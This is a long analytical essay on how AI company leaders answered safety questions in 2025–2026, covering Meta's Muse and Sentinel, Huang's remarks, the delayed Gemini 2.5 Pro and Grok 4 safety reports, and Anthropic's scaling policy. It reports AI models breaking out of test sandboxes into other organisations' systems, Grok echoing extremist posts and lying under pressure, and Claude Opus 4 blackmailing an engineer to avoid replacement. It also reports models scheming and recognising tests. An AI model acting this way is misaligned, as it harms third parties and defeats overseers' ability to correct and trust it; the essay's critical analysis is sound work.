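Meta did address this risk, though not in the parts of the keynote that reporters covered. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a separate agent called Sentinel runs alongside Muse and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Muse asks the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email, and keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Meta's executives acknowledged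 that people who have to approve every small action start approving them without thinking, so Muse carries out lower-risk tasks without asking again once the user has authorised them.

These claims are fairly substantive because a researcher who caught Muse acting online without Sentinel's approval would have shown that one of them was false. But Sentinel can make mistakes, and the launch statement does not say how often it approves something the user would have refused. A record of deleted emails does not restore them. The payment service Muse uses offers free returns on eligible purchases, which may help with an unwanted order but not with an embarrassing message to an employer.

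Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, but it can use people's interactions to train its models unless they opt out. Meta promises that the encrypted version, due by the end of 2026, will prevent even Meta from accessing conversations, which implies that the version on sale does not. This promise is testable because it has a named product and a deadline.

Privacy can also conflict with safety. In describing its safety work on Muse Spark, the model that powers Muse, Meta says it monitors live traffic for unexpected problems. If Meta can't see what an agent is doing, it will need some other way to notice when the agent misbehaves.

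### Evaluators, delays and incentives

On 15 September, eight days before Connect, Zuckerberg wrote on X about how companies could make AI safe without a joint slowdown. The Irish Times reported that he wanted labs to rely on independent evaluators, but his own wording was weaker. Zuckerberg (2026) called engaging evaluators "industry best practice" and said that Meta's AI lab already did so "in several areas", without naming an area or an evaluator.

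Meta does use some outside testing. Irregular was running the test in which the model broke out, and Meta's scientists tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, a framework that researchers at the University of Maryland helped to develop. The university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* explains that the framework gives a model simulated access to risky tools and measures how often it uses them, for instance to hack a competitor. That is more relevant to a disobedient agent than a test of the model's knowledge. But a test designed by outsiders gives less assurance than one that outsiders also choose and whose results they publish without the company's permission.

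Meta's published conclusions also need updating as its models change. Meta said its evaluations confirmed that Muse Spark was not autonomous enough to pose a risk of escaping human control. By the time the Muse agent launched, Meta had released versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 of the model and confirmed the breach at another company. The breach is a good reason to ask whether the earlier finding still holds, though it does not disprove it, because a model can break into a system without being able to escape control for long.

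Zuckerberg's main argument in the post was that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Customers can punish a company for faults they notice and dislike. They have less reason to care about harm to strangers, and the company that Meta's model broke into was not choosing which agent to use. Liability can protect strangers, but it usually applies only after the harm has happened.

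Zuckerberg's best evidence was that Meta had delayed Muse for several months without waiting for rivals to do the same. Like OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay is stronger evidence than an assurance. On X he said it was for "safety and security". He told Stern it was to get "the privacy and security parts" right, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*. In early September Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had said "we have not yet had to pause" work over safety, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports. Both statements can be true, because Meta could delay a product while still developing the model. But in that case the delay is better evidence of care with data than of willingness to stop when a model becomes dangerous.

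Zuckerberg also said in his August essay that Meta's independent directors would get the power to approve its safety criteria and to review whether each release met them. Outsiders could check this if Meta published the criteria. But as the essay acknowledges, Meta is controlled by its founder, which limits how far its board can restrain him.

### Huang's engineering problem

On the day of Zuckerberg's post, Huang appeared at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, asked him directly about safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026). Huang replied that safety was "paramount" but was "an engineering problem", because AI is a complicated computing system. He said a company should not release a product unless it is confident that the product is safe. ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed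 AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026) gives the exchange at length.

He concluded from this that no new laws were needed. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* summarises his argument that companies already want to avoid selling products the market would reject, and already face product liability and cybersecurity laws. In his view, a company should move as fast as it can and pause if it is losing control.

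The summer's incidents partly support Huang, who said that test environments had to be "built in a good way". ITPro notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same testing company, and keeping a model off the internet during a test is an engineering task. But poor sandboxing would not explain why the models broke into other organisations' systems once they had the chance.

Altman replied on the morning of DevDay that safety was also an unsolved scientific problem. This disagreement matters for Huang's rule about confidence. Engineers know from long experience what a successful load test shows about a bridge, but researchers know much less about what a successful alignment test shows about a model, especially if the model can tell that it is being tested. A company could therefore follow the rule sincerely and still be confident for bad reasons.

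The rule also applies to releases, whereas the summer's break-ins happened during testing, before customers could reject the product. Huang went further in late September, when he said that companies with no way to contain their experiments should shut down, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026). He gave a trigger and a severe consequence, but a company would have to admit that containment was impossible, and one that had failed several times could still promise to do better.

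In an interview with CBS News, Huang said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. The reply is explicit, but zero is a much stronger claim than "very unlikely", and calling AI a computing system does not establish it. His answer also leaves out the years after 2030, which Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade includes.

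Huang also questioned the motives of people who warned of disaster. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) takes its title from his remark about them. He suggested that companies calling for a slowdown wanted relief from existing laws. This has some basis, because Amodei's plan might need antitrust waivers. But a self-serving warning can still be true, and Huang has his own interest in faster development, which requires the chips Nvidia sells. He told CBS that Nvidia's success depended on safe AI, the same argument from incentives that Zuckerberg made.

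Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity* that by mid-October Huang was calling for "no incidents" and describing AI as "completely in our control". The Hugging Face breach contradicts him if he meant that companies already had full control. He may instead have meant that they could have it with enough care, in which case he was restating the view that Altman disputed.

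### When rejecting a premise is a fair answer

A speaker who disputes a question should say which premise is wrong and give a reason that others can check. A critic can then rewrite the question without that premise. If nothing is left to ask, the speaker has dealt with the question. Otherwise, the speaker still has to answer what remains or openly decline.

Suppose a reporter asks the head of the fictional company Halden, "Why did you rush H4 out before finishing the safety tests?" The executive could reply, "We didn't. The last test ended on 3 May and we released H4 on 20 May." The dates show that the question's premise was false, so nothing is left to answer. The executive could instead reply, "I reject the idea that speed and safety conflict." That may be true, but the reply is evasive if the executive moves on without saying whether Halden finished the tests before the release.

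Critics could abuse this method by adding new demands when they rewrite the question, so they should remove only what the speaker disputed. The method also can't show whether the speaker is right. Someone can reject a true premise openly, give a bad reason and still not be evasive.

The table applies the criterion to the main safety questions in the September debate, in paraphrase.

| Question | Premise rejected | What is left to ask | Did he answer it? |
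|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI companies slow down together? (Zuckerberg) | Safety requires coordination | How will Meta decide on its own when to wait? | Partly. He cited Muse's delay and the board's new role, but no threshold |
| How can anyone control a superintelligence? (Zuckerberg) | There should be only one | What if many agents, or one that improves itself, act against people? | Partly for agents, through Sentinel. For self-improving AI, he said only that companies should watch and adjust |
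| Must companies slow down to be safe? (Huang) | Speed and safety conflict | How can a company tell that a model is safe enough? | No. He said that it should be confident |
| Should people believe the warnings of extinction? (Huang) | The people giving them are sincere | Are the warnings true? | Yes, with "0% chance", but he gave little reason for that number |

Zuckerberg's rejection of a joint slowdown is legitimate because he said openly what he disagreed with, gave reasons and described what Meta was doing instead. He is less convincing on control, because he assumes that widespread use will prove that companies have solved alignment, which is much of what his critics doubt.

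Huang's opposition to new laws is also a fair answer, because he said no and explained why. Lawsuits over the summer's incidents may show what existing law covers. But he avoided the harder question of what would justify a company's confidence by describing safety as an engineering problem. Benioff could have asked him which test result would be enough to justify it.

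## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: launches without a safety report, 2025

Zuckerberg and Huang faced broad questions whose premises they could dispute. In 2025 Google and xAI faced a much narrower question about where the safety report was for the model each had just released. Google gave several different answers over five months. xAI gave reporters no answer, then published a report six weeks after the launch.

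### What Google had promised

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card at the same time. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe three earlier promises that seemed to require one:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
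- In October 2023 Google accepted a voluntary G7 code, under which companies report their systems' abilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
- At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in them, "if at all".

The Seoul promise let a company withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Nolan and Kahn quote no deadline from any of the three promises. If there was none, Google could publish late without clearly breaking a promise.

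### Google's answers in April

On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". This made clear that a report would appear, but gave only a very general idea of when. The spokesperson did not answer a further question, whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested the model. That omission was evasive, because a yes or no would have revealed nothing dangerous, and Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models, so it evidently had no objection to such tests in principle.

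A day later, according to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because this was an "experimental" release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card at the production launch.

Google published the card sooner than that, on 16 April, while it was still calling the model a "preview". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives the card's length as six pages, and TIME gives it as eight. Only a brief section covered safety tests. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller report once per model family.

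Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, called the card "meager" and noted that it left out important results, such as whether testers had tricked the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. He thought Google either had not finished its tests or was withholding the results until the model's full release. Doshi's account fits the second explanation better. Bankston also worried about the "once per model family" rule, because a version that Google later adapted for coding or cybersecurity could behave quite differently from the model in the report.

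On 28 April Google added a 17-page document on specific evaluations, in which it concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. A longer report followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

The "forthcoming" report did appear, and its results were fairly reassuring, but for more than a month nobody outside Google could have known that. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Google was advertising a better model than theirs, and readers couldn't tell whether it carried the same risk.

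### Whether "experimental" was an answer

Doshi disputed the premise that Google had fully released the model. A reporter could have dropped that premise and still asked why people who were already using the model couldn't read the results of tests Google had already run. Calling the model "experimental" explains at which stage Google normally publishes a model card, but not why finished results had to wait for that stage.

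Google planned to change the model in response to feedback, so an early card could soon have been out of date. That might have been a decent reason to wait, but Google could have put a date on the card and revised it later, as it did within twelve days in April.

The "experimental" label also fitted badly with how widely Google had released the model. Doshi described a limited release, but TIME reports that days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, explaining that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". A company can call a product experimental however many people use it, but the product could do more harm if more people use it.

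Doshi's answer was better than the spokesperson's silence about government testing, because she gave her reason openly and reporters could compare it with Google's conduct. But it was a weak reason for withholding the results.

### The letter from parliamentarians

The dispute resumed on 29 August, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. The campaign group PauseAI UK published the accusation as an open letter to Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. The group's volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The group's page now lists 63 signatories.

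PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) argues that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, even if it is labelled "experimental". The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model and the dates of their tests. All three requests are specific enough that outsiders could check whether Google had met them. The letter is less fair about what Google had already published, because it mentions only a "minimal" card that appeared after a month and leaves out the 17 pages of evaluations and the June report.

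Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said that its models went through "rigorous safety checks" during development, that the UK's AI Security Institute was among the testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This answered the British part of the question Google had skipped in April. Google also named three private testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

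However, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March. Someone who read the statement alone would probably have assumed that the institute checked the model before its release, since a "development process" normally precedes a release. The statement may be literally true, but it is misleading on the point that mattered most to the signatories.

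In Seoul, the companies had promised to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate". The institute's work came too late to count towards that promise if deployment began on 25 March, but it may have been in time if an experimental release is not a deployment. Google's decision to label the release experimental therefore affected both whether it had kept its promise and when it was due to publish a model card.

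### OpenAI's reason for GPT-4.1

OpenAI also released a model, GPT-4.1, without a system card that April, and gave a reason that was easier to check. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Anyone could compare the published scores. The company released those two models the same week with the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*.

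The reason also fits the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than the best existing ones. Google could not have used the same defence because it advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leading model.

A reason that outsiders can check may still be a poor one. Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than the older GPT-4o. They also note that tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have considered it unsafe to release. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. Even if o3 was safe enough to release, that would not show that the weaker GPT-4.1 was too, because safety also depends on how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, and a weaker model can be worse at that.

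OpenAI partly filled the gap in May with a new website showing a selection of its safety results, including some for GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that OpenAI also added the model, which it had built for software developers, to ChatGPT. Its wider release weakened any argument that only specialists would use it.

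OpenAI also published a safety report late that year. TIME reports that it launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The Grok 4 broadcast

Musk and several xAI employees introduced Grok 4 in a livestream on X late on 9 July 2025. The day before, the Grok chatbot, which replies to posts on X, had praised Hitler, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that Musk and his team "didn't once mention" the incident during the demonstration. Engadget's *Elon Musk spent almost an hour talking about Grok* and TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update* report the same omission.

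A transcript of Metacast's *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025) supports them. The recording lasts 37 minutes, so it may lack parts of the broadcast, but it runs from Musk's welcome to the closing "good night".

Musk spoke briefly about safety, between remarks about robots and the future economy. He said the most important thing was for AI to be "maximally truth seeking". He compared AI to a "super genius child" who will outsmart its parents but can still learn from them to be truthful and honourable. A little later he admitted it was somewhat unnerving to create an intelligence far greater than our own. He thought it would most likely be good for humanity, and said even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

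None of this gives an outsider anything to check. Musk did not say how xAI measures truth-seeking or what result would stop a release. A guest whose company had tested Grok 4 on a simulated vending-machine business came closest to discussing safety tests. He said AI systems needed testing in realistic conditions "because otherwise we fly blind". Musk responded by calculating how much a million vending machines could make.

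Nobody could question Musk during the demonstration, so his silence about the antisemitic posts was an omission, like Altman's at DevDay, and not an evasion. It was a worse omission than Altman's, which concerned a model OpenAI had not released. Musk talked about giving AI the right values a day after his company's chatbot had praised Hitler in public, and that episode was the most relevant example he could have discussed.

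### From "too compliant" to an apology

Before the broadcast, Musk had written about the episode in a reply to a user on X. He said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", and that xAI was dealing with it. He did give an explanation, but he attributed the episode mainly to the people who had been writing to Grok.

Two days later xAI apologised for the chatbot's "horrific behavior" and gave a fuller account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use, and they stayed active for 16 hours. By experimenting with the instructions, xAI traced the behaviour to lines that told Grok:

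- not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct
- to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering
- to reply just like a human and keep the exchange engaging

Together these led Grok to echo whatever extremist views were already in a thread. Musk's explanation was partly right, because Grok had followed users' lead. But it did so because of a change xAI had made, and in some cases it produced Nazi references unprompted. xAI was still investigating when Musk wrote his post, so he may not have known the cause.

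The apology is a substantive answer because it gives a time, a duration and the exact wording at fault. A researcher could test that wording in a similar chatbot. The passages Engadget quotes do not explain who approved the update or why xAI's checks missed the problem.

xAI had handled an earlier problem in much the same way. In February 2025 users noticed that someone had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI explained on X that a former OpenAI employee had made the change and that the company had reversed it. xAI did not immediately respond when Fortune (2025) asked about it, though Fortune had written outside normal working hours. On X the company can choose which questions to answer, and a reporter's follow-up is easy to ignore.

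More faults came to light after the launch. Willison noted in *Grok 4* that the new model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts when asked about controversial topics. xAI then confirmed that when Grok 4 was asked for its opinion, it would look up what the company or Musk had said to match its answer to theirs. When asked for its surname, it had searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions and published the details. Buyers would normally look in a model card for any faults of this kind that the company's own tests had found.

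### How xAI dealt with questions and critics

Fortune asked xAI whether a system card for Grok 4 existed and whether the company would release one, but xAI did not respond (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Critics therefore had no explanation to test and dispute, as they had with OpenAI's for GPT-4.1, and could only guess whether xAI had no report, an unfinished report or one it preferred not to show.

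Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. He meant to defend xAI against the charge that it had done no testing, yet his post made the company's silence look worse, because in theory listeners should take silence as bad news when they know a company has the results.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks works for a competitor that markets itself partly on safety and gains if customers think xAI is careless. But anyone could verify his main complaint, that xAI had published no report. He also said that other major labs followed the practice xAI had broken, which was too generous, since Google and OpenAI had both been late in publishing reports that spring.

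Microsoft sells access to Grok 4, so it had less reason to criticise the model. But Microsoft tells customers on its *Grok 4* page that, in its own evaluations, the model was less aligned and scored lower on safety tests than others it offers in the same way.

xAI's dealings with the press had not improved by January 2026, when users were flooding X with sexualised images that Grok had made of women and apparent minors, an episode described in Business Today's *WEF Davos 2026* (2026). Reuters asked xAI about the images of children and received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. In Bull's typology this is an attack on the interviewer. It hardly counts as an evasion, because nobody could mistake it for an answer, but it is less informative than a refusal with a reason. Nor could lawmakers put questions to xAI's owner, SpaceX, at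 a hearing in New York that October, because it was absent.

### What the Grok 4 card contained

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model, so either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests. The card contains a good deal of what Marks had asked for.

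| What xAI tested | Grok 4's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests, including with tricks to get around its safeguards | 0 to 1 percent | |
| Accepting harmful tasks that require several actions | 14 percent | |
| Lying when under pressure to do so | 43 percent | |
| Solving practical problems in virology | 60 percent through the developer interface, 71 percent in the web version | Human experts: 22 percent |
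| Finding mistakes in biology lab procedures | 47 and 44 percent | Human experts: 38 percent |

xAI named biology as the area of highest concern and said it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It judged the overall risk to be low. These are substantive claims, and the virology result is the kind of information that regulators and customers might have wanted on launch day.

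The result on lying is awkward for Musk, who had called truthfulness the most important thing for AI safety. The test, MASK, has 1,000 questions that put a model in situations where lying would be useful. It then compares the model's answers with what the model says it believes when asked separately. Grok 4 contradicted its stated beliefs on 43 percent of the questions, although xAI had instructed it to be honest. Because the test tempts models to lie, this figure does not show how often Grok 4 lied in ordinary conversations. Still, xAI had a way to measure part of the truthfulness Musk was talking about, and Grok 4 did poorly on it.

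The card doesn't show whether xAI was careful before the launch, because it covers the versions and safeguards in place in August and doesn't identify which of those safeguards existed on 9 July. It also doesn't mention the antisemitic posts. It includes a test of whether Grok 4 changes a factual answer to suit the user, for instance about the chemistry of baking soda, but a model could do well on that test and still copy the tone of an extremist thread.

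### Reporting since 2025

All three companies have published safety documents for later models. Google released a model card for Gemini 3 Pro at its launch in November 2025 and said that the UK institute had received early access, which the institute did not have for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has also described its general testing methods in a 28-page report on the OECD's transparency website. It helps readers understand the company's procedures, but it can't replace the test results for a particular model.

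OpenAI now publishes documents for much smaller changes than the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. In autumn 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed system card additions for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update to GPT-6 Luna, as well as a card for GPT-5.5 Instant. The list does not show whether each document appeared on launch day, but "not a frontier model" no longer seems to be OpenAI's usual reason for publishing nothing.

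xAI's practice has changed more than once. It published xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the following April. Both reuse the Grok 4 test of harmful requests, which lets readers compare versions. The second is dated a week before Google Cloud began offering the model, though xAI's own customers may have had it earlier.

By the time of Grok 4.5, xAI was also calling itself SpaceXAI and described its model cards differently. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* says its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities, meaning its strengths and limitations, so that readers can see where it is most useful. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* warns against letting the model make high-stakes medical, legal or financial decisions without human oversight, which is useful advice but not a test result. In 2025 a critic could ask xAI whether a card existed,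 but for its newer models it is more useful to ask which safety tests the card reports.

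## Anthropic's safety claims before its stock market listing, 2026

In spring 2025 reporters had to ask Google where its safety report was. Anthropic published a long safety report with its main release that season and described its model's worst behaviour in detail. Its leaders also warned the public that AI might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore faced the question of why it kept building and releasing models it described in such alarming terms. The question became more pressing as the company prepared to sell shares in November 2026.

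### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84 percent of runs even when, according to the emails, its replacement was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic had designed the test to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

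The card also includes a result that many companies would have preferred not to publish. Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired to test an early version of the model, found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic thought this was largely because the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault Anthropic reduced in later training. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model, and relied on similar tests of its own to conclude that it behaved roughly like others already in use.

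Axios pressed executives about this at Anthropic's developer conference on launch day. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quotes Jan Leike, who leads the company's safety work, as saying "I think we ended up in a really good spot". He added that such behaviour showed why robust testing was necessary. In a separate session, Amodei said that once models could threaten humanity, testing would not be enough, and developers would have to understand a model's workings well enough to be certain it would never cause harm. He said of current models, "They're not at that threshold yet."

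If the question was why the model was safe to release, Leike gave a general reply that no test result could contradict. Amodei named a threshold and a consequence for reaching it. That consequence is demanding because even the companies that build these models can't fully explain how they work. But in the remarks Axios reports, he does not explain how Anthropic would recognise the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was more specific about a different danger, that the model might help a novice terrorist. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic AI Models Demonstrate Coding Prowess, Behavior Risks* (2025) quotes him as saying "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Amodei's threshold must be well above that level.

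Anthropic gave its best answer in the card itself, which listed three reasons for seeing no "major new risk": Anthropic had found no coherent harmful tendencies, the model generally preferred safe behaviour, and it was bad at pursuing harmful aims on its own. A researcher with access to the model could test each of these. The weak point is that Apollo's tests were not repeated, and neither executive explained to Axios why Anthropic had gone ahead anyway.

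This openness led to a backlash on social media, which Goldman (2025) describes in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. Some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought other companies might disclose less to avoid the same treatment. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, had told her before the launch that the company hoped to pressure all AI developers to become safer, a strategy it calls a "race to the top".

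### The dropped commitment to pause

The launch also drew a complaint that Anthropic had broken a promise. In 2023 the company had committed to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company dropped a commitment of this kind in March 2025, less than two months before the launch.

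Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy.

| Version | Wording | When Anthropic would have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | When its ability to build models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures |
| May 2025 | A "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm | When it lacked adequate safeguards |
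| February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its safety recommendations for the whole industry | When it clearly led the field, or when every competitor with a comparable model had strong safeguards and it did not |

The first two rows come from Anthropic (2023) and the last version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* before the rewrite. Under the new version, Anthropic has no duty to pause if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic also acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell whether either condition held. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, but this did not commit it to pausing.

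Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial had also been inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for future models. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

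Amodei defended the change again in October in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei's position was that the company needed flexibility.

These answers are not evasive. Anthropic announced the change, published the old and new versions, and admitted that parts of its plan had failed. Its reasons may also justify a different policy, but most of them do not address the charge that it had broken a promise. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. Anthropic had encouraged them to take it seriously. In *Anthropic's Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy and stressed that it was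 adopting the policy unilaterally.

Competition was also foreseeable. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Whether pausing would leave careless companies ahead is a slightly different question, but anyone who promises to pause alone must expect competitors to continue. The ambiguous tests are a better reason, because Anthropic discovered the ambiguity by trying to apply the policy.

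In Anthropic's defence, it had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and it wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It is therefore more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise than that it broke it. That distinction is little comfort to someone who joined because of the promise, since a commitment to pause is useful only if it still holds when pausing would hurt the company.

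### "Low" risk and METR's review

Anthropic largely replaced the commitment with reporting. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months, and said outside reviewers would examine some of the reports, with access to nearly everything and the freedom to publish their criticisms. thezvi called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", but regular reports give outsiders something to check.

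The second report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. As a result, it revised its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

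"Low" is a weak answer by itself, because without a probability or a range nobody can say what would prove it wrong, so its value depends on the evidence behind it. METR, which had investigated OpenAI's summer incident, published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than readers would otherwise have thought.

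A company that says its models are safe because their capabilities are limited may be right, but the public will also want to know what safeguards are in place. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, citing the models' limited capabilities. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its claim in February that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

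If the models' limited ability is the main protection, how long the risk stays low depends on how fast they improve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November METR found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

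McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. The first, a good one, was that explaining the speed-up would help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. The second was commercial sensitivity, which could be used to justify redacting much more. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, so outsiders can check whether it does.

### What Anthropic told investors

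Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found that risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of 277 in SpaceX's. The comparison is less informative than it seems because companies commonly list a great many risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors may sue a company for leaving out a risk but have little reason to sue it for exaggerating one.

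The content is more useful because readers can compare it with what leaders say elsewhere. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes how the prospectus presents AI that helps build its own successors.

| Subject | Leaders in public | Prospectus |
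|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A 25 percent chance (Amodei, 2025) | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Safety testing | Opus 4 "ended up in a really good spot" (Leike, 2025) | Models may know they are being tested, "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" |
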